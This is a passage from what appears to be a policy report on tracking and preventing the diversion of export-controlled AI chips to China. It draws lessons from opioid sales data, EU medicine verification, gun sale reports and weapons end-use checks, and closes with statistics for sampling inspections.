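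Italy already numbered its medicine packs, but the thieves could still resell stolen ones because they needed only a buyer abroad and a believable invoice. Unauthorized wholesalers in other EU countries supplied invoices that made the stolen stock look like an ordinary purchase, and licensed Italian wholesalers then sold it on. The final buyers included parallel traders, which legally buy medicine where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so Italian Herceptin wouldn't have seemed unusual to them.

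The European system that started in 2019 would make it harder, but not impossible, to resell drugs stolen from a hospital. A hospital may check its packs out of the system at any time while it holds them. If it does so on arrival, a stolen pack is already inactive and the next scan raises an alert. If it waits until a nurse needs the vial, a pack stolen from the store is still active, and someone has to notice the theft and report the pack's serial number before the thief sells it.

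The same choice of when to record applies to chips. A chip that an operator registers on delivery and never checks again is like a drug pack that sits unscanned in a hospital store.

### How chips are resold

An AI chip's records usually end with a firm that says it will use the chip. Several kinds of business operate beyond that point. A *distributor* buys servers and resells them, sometimes with the maker's authorization. A *broker* brings a buyer and a seller together and may never handle the goods. A *front company* lets someone else buy under its name, as the Malaysian shell company did for the 2,400 H100s. One person can act as all three.

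C4ADS found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, so the average shipment was worth less than one new eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months from companies without credentials, often as one item in a much larger contract. These numbers are small, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named.

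Inside China the trade is open enough for reporters to measure, and Epoch AI collected what they found:

| Report | Sellers | Size of trade |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | More than 70 online; reporters spoke to 25 | Many sold dozens of chips a month |
| New York Times, August 2024 | Nearly 100 stores; the reporter spoke to 11 | Orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one of 2,000 |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | One firm, Gate of the Era, sold nearly $400 million worth | More than $1 billion worth in about three months |

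If the Financial Times figures are right, one reseller handled more than a third of the trade the newspaper found. A rule aimed at large sales might therefore catch much of the volume while missing most of the sellers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips (range 57 to 96 percent) pass through middlemen and the rest go straight to users who arranged their own imports. Those users don't advertise, so a search of the marketplaces would miss them.

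About a dozen small firms were repairing banned chips by July 2025, according to Reuters. One in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 a month and could test them under data center conditions in a room with space for 256 servers. Another was repairing about 200 a month and charging about a tenth of a chip's original price. Some of the chips may have entered China legally before October 2022. The number of repairs therefore doesn't show how many chips were smuggled, but the repairs do show that owners expect to keep the chips running for years without the manufacturer's help.

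### Renting computing power

A company that can't legally buy an AI chip can often rent one abroad without the chip moving. A developer in Shanghai, for example, can log in to a Malaysian cloud provider's servers, upload its data, train a model and download the result.

US law has mostly allowed foreign customers to use AI chips remotely. The main export control statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and BIS doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that this was still the general position at the end of July, with exceptions. Giving a foreign customer access to controlled technology, rather than just computing power, can count as an export, and Americans who help with certain activities may need a license.

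BIS can also attach conditions to chips when it licenses their export. Licenses to export H200s to China require exporters to disclose likely remote users and forbid unauthorized remote access by third parties, as Tang and Tran describe. So a Chinese firm that imports H200s under a license may face tighter limits on renting them out than a Malaysian firm that bought its chips before it needed a license.

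The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clear authority over rentals. It covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, and it lets BIS decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. A separate bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

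Congress may soon pass three chip bills as part of the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to add them. One includes language on Chinese firms' use of overseas data centers. The defense bill hadn't become law when Faisal wrote, and even if it passes, BIS would still have to write the detailed rules.

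Chip rentals are in some ways easier to police than chip sales. The provider measures usage for billing and can cut a customer off immediately, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. Identifying the customer is difficult, though, and Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese users have hidden behind intermediaries.

Developers can also get around a limit by splitting up their work. If providers had to report any customer who rents 10,000 chips or more, a developer could rent 1,000 from each of ten providers without being reported. Catching that developer would require lowering the limit to 1,000, which would also cover many universities and startups with nothing to hide. Members of Tang and Tran's working group made the same point, though some thought a sensible limit would still not affect most users.

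Tighter rental rules could also increase smuggling, because a developer who can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to buy smuggled ones from a broker in Shenzhen. That isn't reason enough to keep the rental gap, but BIS would need to watch rentals and smuggling at the same time.

### Making sellers know their buyers

The most direct remedy is to require each seller to identify its buyers and refuse suspicious ones. The seller is often the last honest party in the chain and has the buyer's documents, payment details and answers to its questions. The proposed sale to a Thai company, for example, fell through after the California seller and the chipmaker both asked questions.

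Gun sellers can easily ignore signs of trafficking. Between April and July 2022, one member of a trafficking ring bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from one Mississippi shop in five transactions. Six people went to prison, and Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, says the shop faced no consequences. Everytown chose a striking example, but any shop assistant could recognize repeated purchases of the same pistol as a warning sign.

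But a front company can prepare for questions, and a check takes an honest seller time and may lose them a sale. Checks also rely on managers listening to their staff, and the Boyds did not listen to theirs. Tang and Tran expect any end-use check on chips already in China to be hard to verify, because firms can redirect the hardware and shell companies can hide who benefits. They add that each extra condition gives Beijing another reason to favor Chinese chips.

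The duty seems most useful for bulk sales outside China, where a seller has time to visit the site and a 2,000-chip order justifies the effort. It would work better if sellers could be penalized for ignoring obvious warning signs, since current law gives them a reason not to look.

### Requiring notice of a resale

Rules that require owners to give notice when they resell chips, such as the draft from Grunewald and Fist, would extend the record from the first buyer to the latest one. The main argument for them is that they would give honest owners a clear duty to report sales and make it an offense to hide one. A company that sold 800 chips without notice would have broken the law even if investigators couldn't prove that it knew where the chips were going.

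Smugglers would probably ignore a notice rule, and private gun sales in Colorado and Washington suggest that some ordinary owners would too. Chips have two advantages over guns: their owners are mostly companies with accountants, and a large data center is harder to hide than a pistol. Without inspections, though, the notices might come mainly from the firms least likely to smuggle.

### Withdrawing warranty and software support

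Nvidia could refuse to repair or update chips that turn up with the wrong owner. This would cost the government almost nothing and would affect the current holder, even after several resales. AI chips depend on their maker's software more than most smuggled goods do.

Much of this remedy is already in place, since Nvidia says it supports only authorized products. That is partly why the Shenzhen repair firms exist. Anyone can download most of the basic software, and a chip that works today will keep working without updates, though its owner may miss security fixes and later improvements. An innocent company that bought a used server could also lose support because of something an earlier owner did.

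A stronger version would offer support only to customers who accept monitoring. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, firms that mainly rent out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Large legitimate customers will probably accept this because they need the next generation of chips, but the threat of being cut off means much less to a buyer who never expected to deal with Nvidia.

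### Buying chips back

Makers or governments could offer to buy used chips, so that fewer reach the second-hand market. The case for this will get stronger as chips age. Tang and Tran note that US data centers are already retiring H200s, which are still better than anything China can make in quantity. Operators may not care much who takes their old servers, and a guaranteed buyer would be convenient for them.

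A maker that wanted to buy back its servers would have trouble setting a price. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so a $300,000 server might fetch $450,000 to $600,000. A lower offer wouldn't tempt anyone already willing to smuggle, but a higher one would let people profit by buying new servers and selling them back to the maker.

American cities have bought back guns, but *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) found no evidence that these programs reduced gun crime, probably in part because the people who hand in guns are seldom the ones who would have used them in a crime. A chip buy-back would have the same selection problem, but it could still be worthwhile if the maker wrote it into the original sales contract. The contract could require the operator to return each server or prove that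 it was destroyed, so the maker would know which serial numbers to expect back and when.

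## Spotting diversion in sales and scan data

Diversion can leave signs in the records long before anyone recovers an item. The school clerk might see that a teacher with 25 pupils has signed out 60 laptops. A pupil might hand in laptop 214 while the list shows that another pupil still has it. Or teachers might be able to account for only 260 of the 300 laptops the school paid for. None of this proves theft (the teacher may be collecting laptops for a colleague, for example), but it gives the clerk someone to ask.

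Odd quantities are the easiest of these signs to look for because finding them doesn't require serial numbers. American officials had records of such quantities for years while the opioid epidemic grew.

### Pain pills in small towns

Manufacturers and distributors of strong painkillers must report their sales at least once a quarter to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs. The reports go into a database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. Each record gives the drug, the quantity, and the names and addresses of the distributor and the pharmacy, according to the academic website *Alabama's Opioid Crisis, 2006–2012* (2019). The records have no serial numbers for individual packages, and DEA settled on their format in the late 1970s, long before packages had any.

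Federal rules also require distributors to look for customer orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart from a customer's normal pattern. Distributors must report these orders to DEA without filling them.

Drug companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, according to WUSF's *Opioid Epidemic 'Road Map' Shows 76 Billion Pills Distributed* (2019). That was enough for 36 pills a year for every person in the country. Shipments peaked at 12.8 billion in 2011 and fell to 7.1 billion in 2019, as Rich and Ovalle (2023) report in *Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged*. Hackley, who writes for a local newspaper in Ohio, puts the total for 2006 to 2019 at more than 145 billion.

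A national total can't show how many pills were diverted, but the deliveries to particular pharmacies were hard to explain. The figures below for Kermit and Williamson come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), and the Mount Gay-Shamrock figure comes from a hearing statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). The Sun Journal, reprinting a Washington Post analysis, reported the figure for Clinton County, where one family-run shop bought more pills relative to its county's population than any other retail pharmacy in the country.

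| Place | Residents | Pharmacies | Pills received | Pills per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kermit, West Virginia | 406 | 1 | about 13 million, 2006–2012 | about 4,600 |
| Mount Gay-Shamrock, West Virginia | 1,779 | 1 | more than 16.5 million, 2006–2016 | about 840 |
| Williamson, West Virginia | about 3,000 | 2 | 20.8 million, 2006–2016 | about 630 |
| Clinton County, Kentucky | about 10,000 | 1 | nearly 6.8 million, 2006–2012 | 96 |

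The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because a pharmacy also serves people from outside its town. Comparing the pharmacy with similar ones nearby is fairer. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area as Sav-Rite, the Kermit pharmacy, each received between 1.5 and 2.7 million doses over 11 years. Sav-Rite received its 13 million in seven years, so it took in nearly eight times as much per year as the busiest of the four. Its owner later went to prison on charges related to running a pill mill, a business that supplies painkillers to people with no medical need for them.

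Sudden growth in deliveries was another sign of diversion. In 2007 the distributor H.D. Smith raised its monthly hydrocodone deliveries to a pharmacy in Williamson from 19,100 doses to 224,400 within five months. The company gave the committee no documents that explained the increase.

The distributors were supposed to catch this themselves, and several had set monthly limits above which an order would be marked as suspicious. But the limits were set by employees of the same firms that made the sales. In June 2008 Cardinal Health raised the hydrocodone limit for another Williamson pharmacy five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses a month, about fifteen times the original limit. The pharmacy never reached the new limit in the roughly three years it applied, so the limit never marked an order as suspicious. McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, sent DEA no suspicious-order reports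 about West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then sent more than 10,000 in under four and a half years.

Even a careful distributor could see only its own sales. When one cut off a suspect pharmacy, another often began supplying it. The pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock went through several suppliers this way. Only DEA had every distributor's sales figures and could add them up.

### What DEA did with the figures

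DEA mostly used ARCOS to strengthen a case after a tip or undercover work had already identified a suspect. Its officials blamed the quality of the data. Firms didn't have to correct an error until they filed their next report, often three months later, and DEA staff spent more time fixing the reports than studying them. DEA was also short of people. In 2006, it had two diversion investigators for all of West Virginia, which was tied for the highest rate of overdose deaths in the country.

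The committee wasn't fully persuaded, because it found that DEA had been able to use October 2005 data to question McKesson about its sales to six internet pharmacies in Florida. Robert Patterson, DEA's acting head, told a hearing in March 2018 that DEA had used the data "in a very reactive way", and agreed that anybody who looked at the raw figures would have seen the shipments to Kermit.

The Justice Department Inspector General's 2019 *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* found that DEA often had to wait a full year before ARCOS was complete enough to analyze, because some firms reported monthly and others quarterly. A pharmacy that started ordering heavily in January 2018 might not have stood out until 2019. ARCOS also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which medical examiners in Florida had found in 949 people who died of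 overdoses.

The reports of suspicious orders were in worse shape. DEA had set up a central database for them in 2008, but most firms sent their reports to local DEA offices, and nobody copied them into the database. In 2017 the database, which one DEA manager called a "joke", held reports from eight of the about 1,400 firms that were supposed to file them. Those eight were there because DEA had caught them breaking its rules and made them report to headquarters. When the inspectors asked local offices for the other reports, staff couldn't find them.

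The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the same systems a few months later in *Drug Control* (2020). DEA officials could point to only one analysis that they ran with a computer algorithm, a quarterly comparison of an area's drug purchases with its population. Some local offices still kept reports of suspicious orders on paper. GAO suggested that DEA also look for firms that delete unusual numbers of transactions, or that claim to have destroyed drugs instead of selling them. DEA could also compare what each firm acquired with what it sold, destroyed or still held. And it could compare drug orders with prescriptions, since an area where orders rise and prescriptions don't deserves a closer look.

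Better analysis couldn't have fixed everything, because DEA was sometimes slow to act. In 2009 investigators raided and closed another shop belonging to the Kermit pharmacy's owner, but DEA let the Kermit shop keep its registration for more than two further years, during which it received between one and two million more doses. DEA's emergency orders suspending a pharmacy, doctor or distributor fell from 58 in fiscal year 2011 to five in 2015, partly because its lawyers had begun asking for more evidence.

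### What changed later

Some of the fixes were simple. Since April 2016 the online form has flagged errors that a firm must correct before it can submit its report. In 2017 DEA headquarters began sending local offices lists of the largest buyers in their areas. In early 2018 its analysts went through 80 million transaction reports and produced 366 leads, 188 of which became active investigations. That year DEA also gave distributors a tool that shows how many other firms supply a customer and how much they sell to it.

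A law passed in October 2018 required a working central database of suspicious orders, which opened a year later. Firms using it must say why an order looks suspicious, although at first they could report by fax or telephone instead. In February 2021 the Justice Department introduced a platform that helps users find geographic trends and outliers in drug sales, and DEA began using another new data system that July. GAO has since marked all four of its recommendations as implemented. It had earlier objected that DEA measured its success by the number of leads it produced, which isn't the same as the amount of diversion it prevented.

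Pill shipments fell 45 percent between 2011 and 2019, but it is hard to credit better analysis because the drop began years before DEA made much use of its data. Rich and Ovalle also cite police action against pill mills, tighter federal rules on hydrocodone and a change in doctors' attitudes. Overdose deaths kept rising as users moved to heroin and then fentanyl.

Quantities alone were enough to pick out the worst buyers in this case, so a chip regulator could start with a quarterly list of how many chips each firm sold to each customer. Sellers already have these figures on file. Suspicious buyers would be harder to track for chips, though, because a smuggler can set up a new company for each order. Every American pharmacy has a DEA registration, so a suspicious one has a fixed name and address and a history.

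### False alerts in European pharmacies

The European medicines system flags impossible sequences, such as a pharmacist scanning a pack that another pharmacy has already dispensed. When it started in 2019, it produced far too many alerts. RAPS reported that the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub, put the false-alert rate at 3 percent.

One cause of false alerts was that manufacturers released packs without first uploading their serial numbers, so each pack raised an alert when scanned. EMVO estimated that up to 2,000 products could run short if pharmacists held back every pack that raised an alert. It proposed that they keep dispensing such packs until false alerts had fallen at least a hundredfold. A pharmacist who followed this advice could have dispensed a fake along with the genuine packs.

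Pharmacies caused false alerts too, for example by trying to check out the same pack twice. In 2022 software teams in the UK and Romania offered pharmacies a feature to prevent this, and EMVO introduced a system for managing alerts, according to a log of rule changes kept by the software company TraceLink. Regulators also sorted alerts by likely cause. Under British advice summarized in *Safety Features*, a company that learns of a data error has to tell the regulator only if it suspects a fake after investigating. By the end of May 2022, Ireland was confident enough to stop pharmacists from dispensing a pack that had raised an alert until the cause was resolved.

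Progress has been uneven. A 2024 report published by the Council of the EU still described false alerts as too frequent in some national systems, and many pharmacies hadn't connected at all. By December 2025 the alert rate across Europe was 0.08 percent, down 56 percent since January 2023, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*. Finland's rate was lower still, at about one alert per 10,000 checks in 2025, which the Finnish verification body calls a record low (FiMVO, 2026).

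If 3 percent and 0.08 percent measure the same thing, the rate has fallen nearly fortyfold in seven years, a real achievement but well short of a hundredfold. Because the system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, even 0.08 percent could mean about 11 million alerts. Nearly all of these must be false. If even one in a hundred came from a fake, there would be more than 100,000 fake packs a year in legal pharmacies and warehouses, and the handful of fake Ozempic pens that led to a Europe-wide warning in 2023 would have drawn little attention.

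### Reports of multiple gun sales

American gun dealers report to ATF when somebody buys several handguns within a few days. These reports work much like suspicious-order reports, since traffickers and straw purchasers are more likely to buy in bulk. The sale usually still goes through, and the report gives investigators a lead.

In 2023, 9.5 percent of the crime guns that ATF traced to a purchaser (39,094 of 411,207) came from a multiple sale. The share was 7.7 percent in 2017 and peaked at 10 percent in 2021. Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, wrote in the foreword to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* that the number of these guns had risen 102 percent between 2017 and 2023. He took this to mean that it had become twice as common for a multiple sale to include a gun later involved in a crime.

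That reading is too strong. ATF traced 63 percent more guns to a purchaser in 2023 than in 2017, so most of the doubling comes from more tracing. To know whether multiple sales had become riskier, ATF would have to calculate what share of the guns bought in multiple sales was later traced.

A similar calculation suggests that multiple-sale reports are a weak signal on their own. If dealers sold about 20 million guns in 2021, as they did in 2020, multiple sales (1.5 million guns) made up 7 or 8 percent of the total, not far below their 10 percent share of traced guns. The comparison is rough because the reports mostly cover handguns and the traced guns were sold over many years. Still, most people who buy two pistols in a week are evidently not traffickers. The reports are probably most useful when the same name keeps appearing.

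A multiple-sale rule would be almost useless for chips, because nearly every legitimate buyer orders hundreds at a time. A regulator would have to look for orders that are unusually large for the buyer, such as 2,000 chips for a company registered last month.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose BIS had a list of one million exported chips and a test that looked for signs of diversion in their records. The test flags 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Even with a test this accurate, whether the flags are worth following up depends mostly on how many of the million chips have been diverted.

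| | If 2% of chips are diverted | If 0.1% of chips are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Diverted chips that the test flags | 18,000 | 900 |
| Other chips | 980,000 | 999,000 |
| Other chips that the test flags | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| All flags | 27,800 | 10,890 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 65% | about 8% |

The number of false flags is nearly the same in both columns because few chips are missing in either. In the right-hand column, an inspector would expect to find one missing chip for every twelve flags followed up. After a few months, the inspector might well start to treat the flags as Europe's pharmacists were told to treat theirs.

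Reducing false flags would raise the share of correct flags far more than catching more diverted chips would. A test that flagged every diverted chip would raise that share in the right-hand column only from 8 to 9 percent. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.08 percent of chips that hadn't been diverted, the alert rate the European system has now reached, about 53 percent of flags would be correct. A chip regulator would therefore do well to spend its first few years cleaning up serial numbers and addresses, even though that work wouldn't itself catch smugglers.

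Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is closer to the rate in the left-hand column. The rate is presumably close to zero at the largest American cloud companies and much higher among new resellers in Southeast Asia. Running the same test on both groups would make the correct flags from the resellers hard to find among the false ones from the cloud companies, so BIS should test the riskier buyers first and check the rest occasionally at random.

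False flags are also easier to clear for chips than for pills, because chips sit together in large numbers. Ten thousand false flags might come from only a few data centers, and one visit to each could clear them all. But a single wrong assumption about one big customer could produce all ten thousand.

### The Megaspeed gap

The best-known warning sign in the chip trade is the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed is a cloud company registered in Singapore that rents out AI chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its clients include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Bloomberg's reporters compared the two numbers. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according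 to Thairath, a Thai news outlet. More than half were from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia had cataloged Megaspeed's equipment across its sites and counted the equivalent of some 86,000 processors, according to Bloomberg's report as quoted by Epoch AI.

That left about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for. Tom's Hardware also reports that the imports looked large next to Megaspeed's declared data center capacity, and that American and Singaporean authorities were examining whether the company had passed chips on to China.

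Megaspeed rejects the allegations. It says it operates from Singapore and follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to a summary of the Bloomberg report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In the same summary, an Nvidia spokesperson says that the chipmaker found no evidence of diversion, that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, and that its services are permitted. C4ADS, however, traced Megaspeed's ultimate owners through a network of firms and concluded that some of them may have ties to China.

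The gap may have innocent explanations. New servers can wait for months in a warehouse or in transit, particularly when a company is growing this quickly, and a catalog made in one month won't match customs figures that run to another. Epoch AI allowed for this by including zero in its estimated range for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, which also suggests an innocent explanation, but Nvidia has a large customer to defend, and a physical count by officials would be more convincing.

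Whatever the truth, the comparison was a sensible reason to ask questions, and reporters made it with customs data, without serial numbers. BIS could run the same check on every large importer if it had reliable counts of the chips each one bought and the chips each one has on site. The on-site count is much harder to get.

Prosecutors describe a similar mismatch in the Supermicro case. In an indictment passage quoted by Epoch AI, they say the Southeast Asian company that received the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying. BIS had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment became public, so in this case someone in government seems to have noticed.

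A capacity check like this is hard for a smuggler to beat cheaply, because a building with the power supply and cooling for several thousand servers is harder to fake than a customer. A front company can still rent such a building, as the company behind the 2,400 H100s did in Malaysia. BIS could respond by checking whether two buyers have claimed the same building, which again requires comparing different sellers' records.

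### Clues in Chinese records

Diverted chips can also leave a trail after they reach China, because buyers there file ordinary paperwork. C4ADS searched government procurement records and found the 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The chips were worth about $1.7 million, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. C4ADS found the 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data.

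C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Fifty-six chips are only about one in 8,000 of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. Private companies that buy chips don't publish tenders, so a search of procurement records misses them. These records can't be used to estimate how much smuggling there is, but they are useful because each one names a buyer and a seller, and the seller must have got the chips from somebody.

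Tax records can expose bigger deals. Invoices held by China's tax authority showed that Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents AI servers, had obtained about 300 servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Supermicro made most of the servers and Dell made the rest. It isn't clear where Sharetronic got them. The invoices identify the server models but apparently not the individual machines, so an investigator could ask Supermicro and Dell about those models but would still need a serial number to find out which customer had passed the servers on.

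Researchers can use these records only as long as China leaves them open. Publishing a finding also alerts later buyers, who could easily defeat a search for Nvidia chip names by describing a server as office equipment.

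## Inspecting stock in person

To settle a question like the Megaspeed gap, somebody has to walk through the data centers and count the chips. Export officials call this an *end-use check*, a visit to confirm that an exported item is where, and with whom, the exporter said it would be. The United States has used these checks for decades to track weapons it gives or sells abroad, and government auditors have written a good deal about how they go wrong.

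Suppose the school clerk has one afternoon to check 300 laptops in 12 classrooms.

1. Choose the sites. The clerk picks three classrooms that have lost laptops before, and draws a fourth from a hat so that no teacher can count on being skipped.
2. Choose the sample. In each room the clerk picks ten numbers from the list, because a teacher asked for ten laptops would bring out the ones that are there.
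3. Match the items to the records. The clerk reads each tag, then picks a few laptops lying around the room and looks for them on the list.
4. Test that the items are genuine. The clerk turns each laptop on, since an empty case with the right tag would have passed until now.
5. Resolve the discrepancies. Laptop 214 is missing, and the teacher says it is being repaired. The clerk calls the repair shop, sets a date to see the laptop and writes down what happened.

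BIS specialists use shipping records, license records and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments, and its export control officers, based at American embassies and consulates, make the visits. The specialist then rates the check. It is *favorable* if the buyer is using the item as the license and the rules allow, and *unfavorable* if there are signs of diversion or another violation. It is *unverified* if the officer couldn't finish, perhaps because the buyer refused or couldn't be found. After an unfavorable or unverified check, the specialist should put the buyer on a watch list, and if the check was unfavorable, should also open a lead for investigators.

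BIS has been bad at that last step. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at all 642 checks that BIS had approved on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Specialists had left 99 open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but nobody had rated them and sent them to a supervisor, which BIS guidance says should take ten days at most. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to open a lead in five cases and to put buyers on its watch list in 13. Its software couldn't warn a supervisor that a check was overdue, and its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

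The 642 checks covered about one in every 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong, but most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. A more useful figure would be the share of controlled goods that BIS checks, which the audit doesn't include.

### Counting American weapons in Ukraine

The Defense Department (DoD) has stricter rules for its most sensitive weapons, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night vision devices. A country that receives them must let American staff assess its storage sites and count every item by serial number, first within 90 days of arrival and then once a year.

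Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made in-person inspections there impossible for a time. The American embassy in Kyiv closed, and DoD staff counted nothing until July, when they moved to supply hubs in neighboring countries and began checking some weapons bound for Ukraine. They resumed limited counts inside the country that October.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of June 2, 2023, serial-number counts were overdue for more than $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in weapons under this monitoring in Ukraine, or 59 percent by value. It attributed the delays to too few staff, limits on their travel, no wartime procedures until December 2022, and poor checks on the data in the central database.

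A reader could easily take this to mean that a billion dollars' worth of missiles had disappeared. But an overdue count means only that nobody had read the serial number in time. The missile might have been in a Ukrainian depot, or a soldier might have fired it. The inspector general said that looking for diversion was outside the scope of the evaluation. Anyone reporting on chips would need to keep the same categories apart:

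| Status | Meaning | Example with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | Nobody has checked the item by the deadline | A server at a site that no inspector has visited |
| Used up | The holder has reported that the item no longer exists | A failed chip that the owner scrapped |
| Missing | An inspector looked for the item and didn't find it | An empty rack where the records list a server |
| Diverted | Evidence shows that it went somewhere the law doesn't allow | The same chip turning up in Shenzhen |

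The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) shows that much of the problem was a lack of counting. By May 2024, the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, worth $200 million, while the total stock had grown to $2.61 billion. Much of the improvement came from letting the Ukrainian forces report their own inventories, partly with barcode scanners. Self-reporting is weaker evidence than a visit because the forces being checked supply the count, but it's much better than no count.

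Weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine were harder to follow. For 30 percent of them, the American database had no inventory data, because DoD and the State Department had never agreed on who should tell the American staff in each country about a transfer. A resale notice would close the same gap for chips.

In June 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* recommended that DoD look for ways to record every serial number at the hubs in Poland, before the weapons crossed the border. The same advice suits chips well, because server makers and distributors could record the number on every board before delivery, while the goods are still in the hands of a firm that has to cooperate.

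Even after a complete count, somebody has to decide what a discrepancy means. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that in February 2025 DoD was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have violated the terms on which the United States supplied weapons. The State Department must report serious violations to Congress. It had reported three since 2019, but it couldn't show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents needed reporting.

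### Checks on weapons sold by companies

The State Department runs its own program, Blue Lantern, for weapons that American companies sell abroad under its licenses. Its staff may check a buyer before State grants the license, before the goods ship or after they arrive.

In fiscal year 2025 the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to a summary of its annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of the closed checks, 27 percent were unfavorable, down from more than a third the year before.

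| Reason for an unfavorable result | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Unreliable foreign party, or damaging information about it | 27 | 29 |
| Unable to confirm the order or the delivery | 10 | 20 |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| Insecure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 column adds up to 118, but 27 percent of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason.

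None of these reasons proves diversion, and the 27 percent isn't a diversion rate. It doesn't represent weapons sales in general either, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help decide whom to check. The fall from a third to 27 percent could mean that buyers behaved better or that officials checked less suspicious ones. The regional figures vary even more. In South and Central Asia the unfavorable share rose from 17 to 50 percent, but the region had only about 16 of the new checks.

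The rise in refusals is the most interesting change for chips. When a buyer turns an inspector away, the department learns something and can deny the buyer's next license. Chip regulators could do the same to any cloud company that wants next year's chips. They should also publish refusals separately from confirmed problems, as BIS's ratings would allow.

### How many items to check

Nobody can check every chip in a large data center, so an inspector needs to know how much a sample can show. Let *d* be the share of the items that have gone missing and *n* the number that the inspector picks at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *d* of being an item that is still there. The chance that all *n* picks are there is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one missing item is

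1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. Sixty random picks work about as well among 100,000 chips as among 5,000, which makes sampling attractive for large stocks. For a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip, the inspector needs roughly 3 ÷ *d* picks, where *d* is the share of chips missing, so 60 for a 5 percent loss and 300 for a 1 percent loss.

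The formula assumes that the inspector can recognize a missing item. If the owner has replaced nine out of every ten missing chips with convincing replicas, the inspector can spot only a tenth of the losses, and *d* shrinks to a tenth of its real size.

| Share of chips missing | Chips checked | Chance of finding one, no replicas | Chance if replicas cover nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 45% | 6% |
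| 1% | 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 5% | 60 | 95% | 26% |
| 5% | 300 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 50% | 60 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If replicas cover every missing chip, the chance is zero however many the inspector checks.

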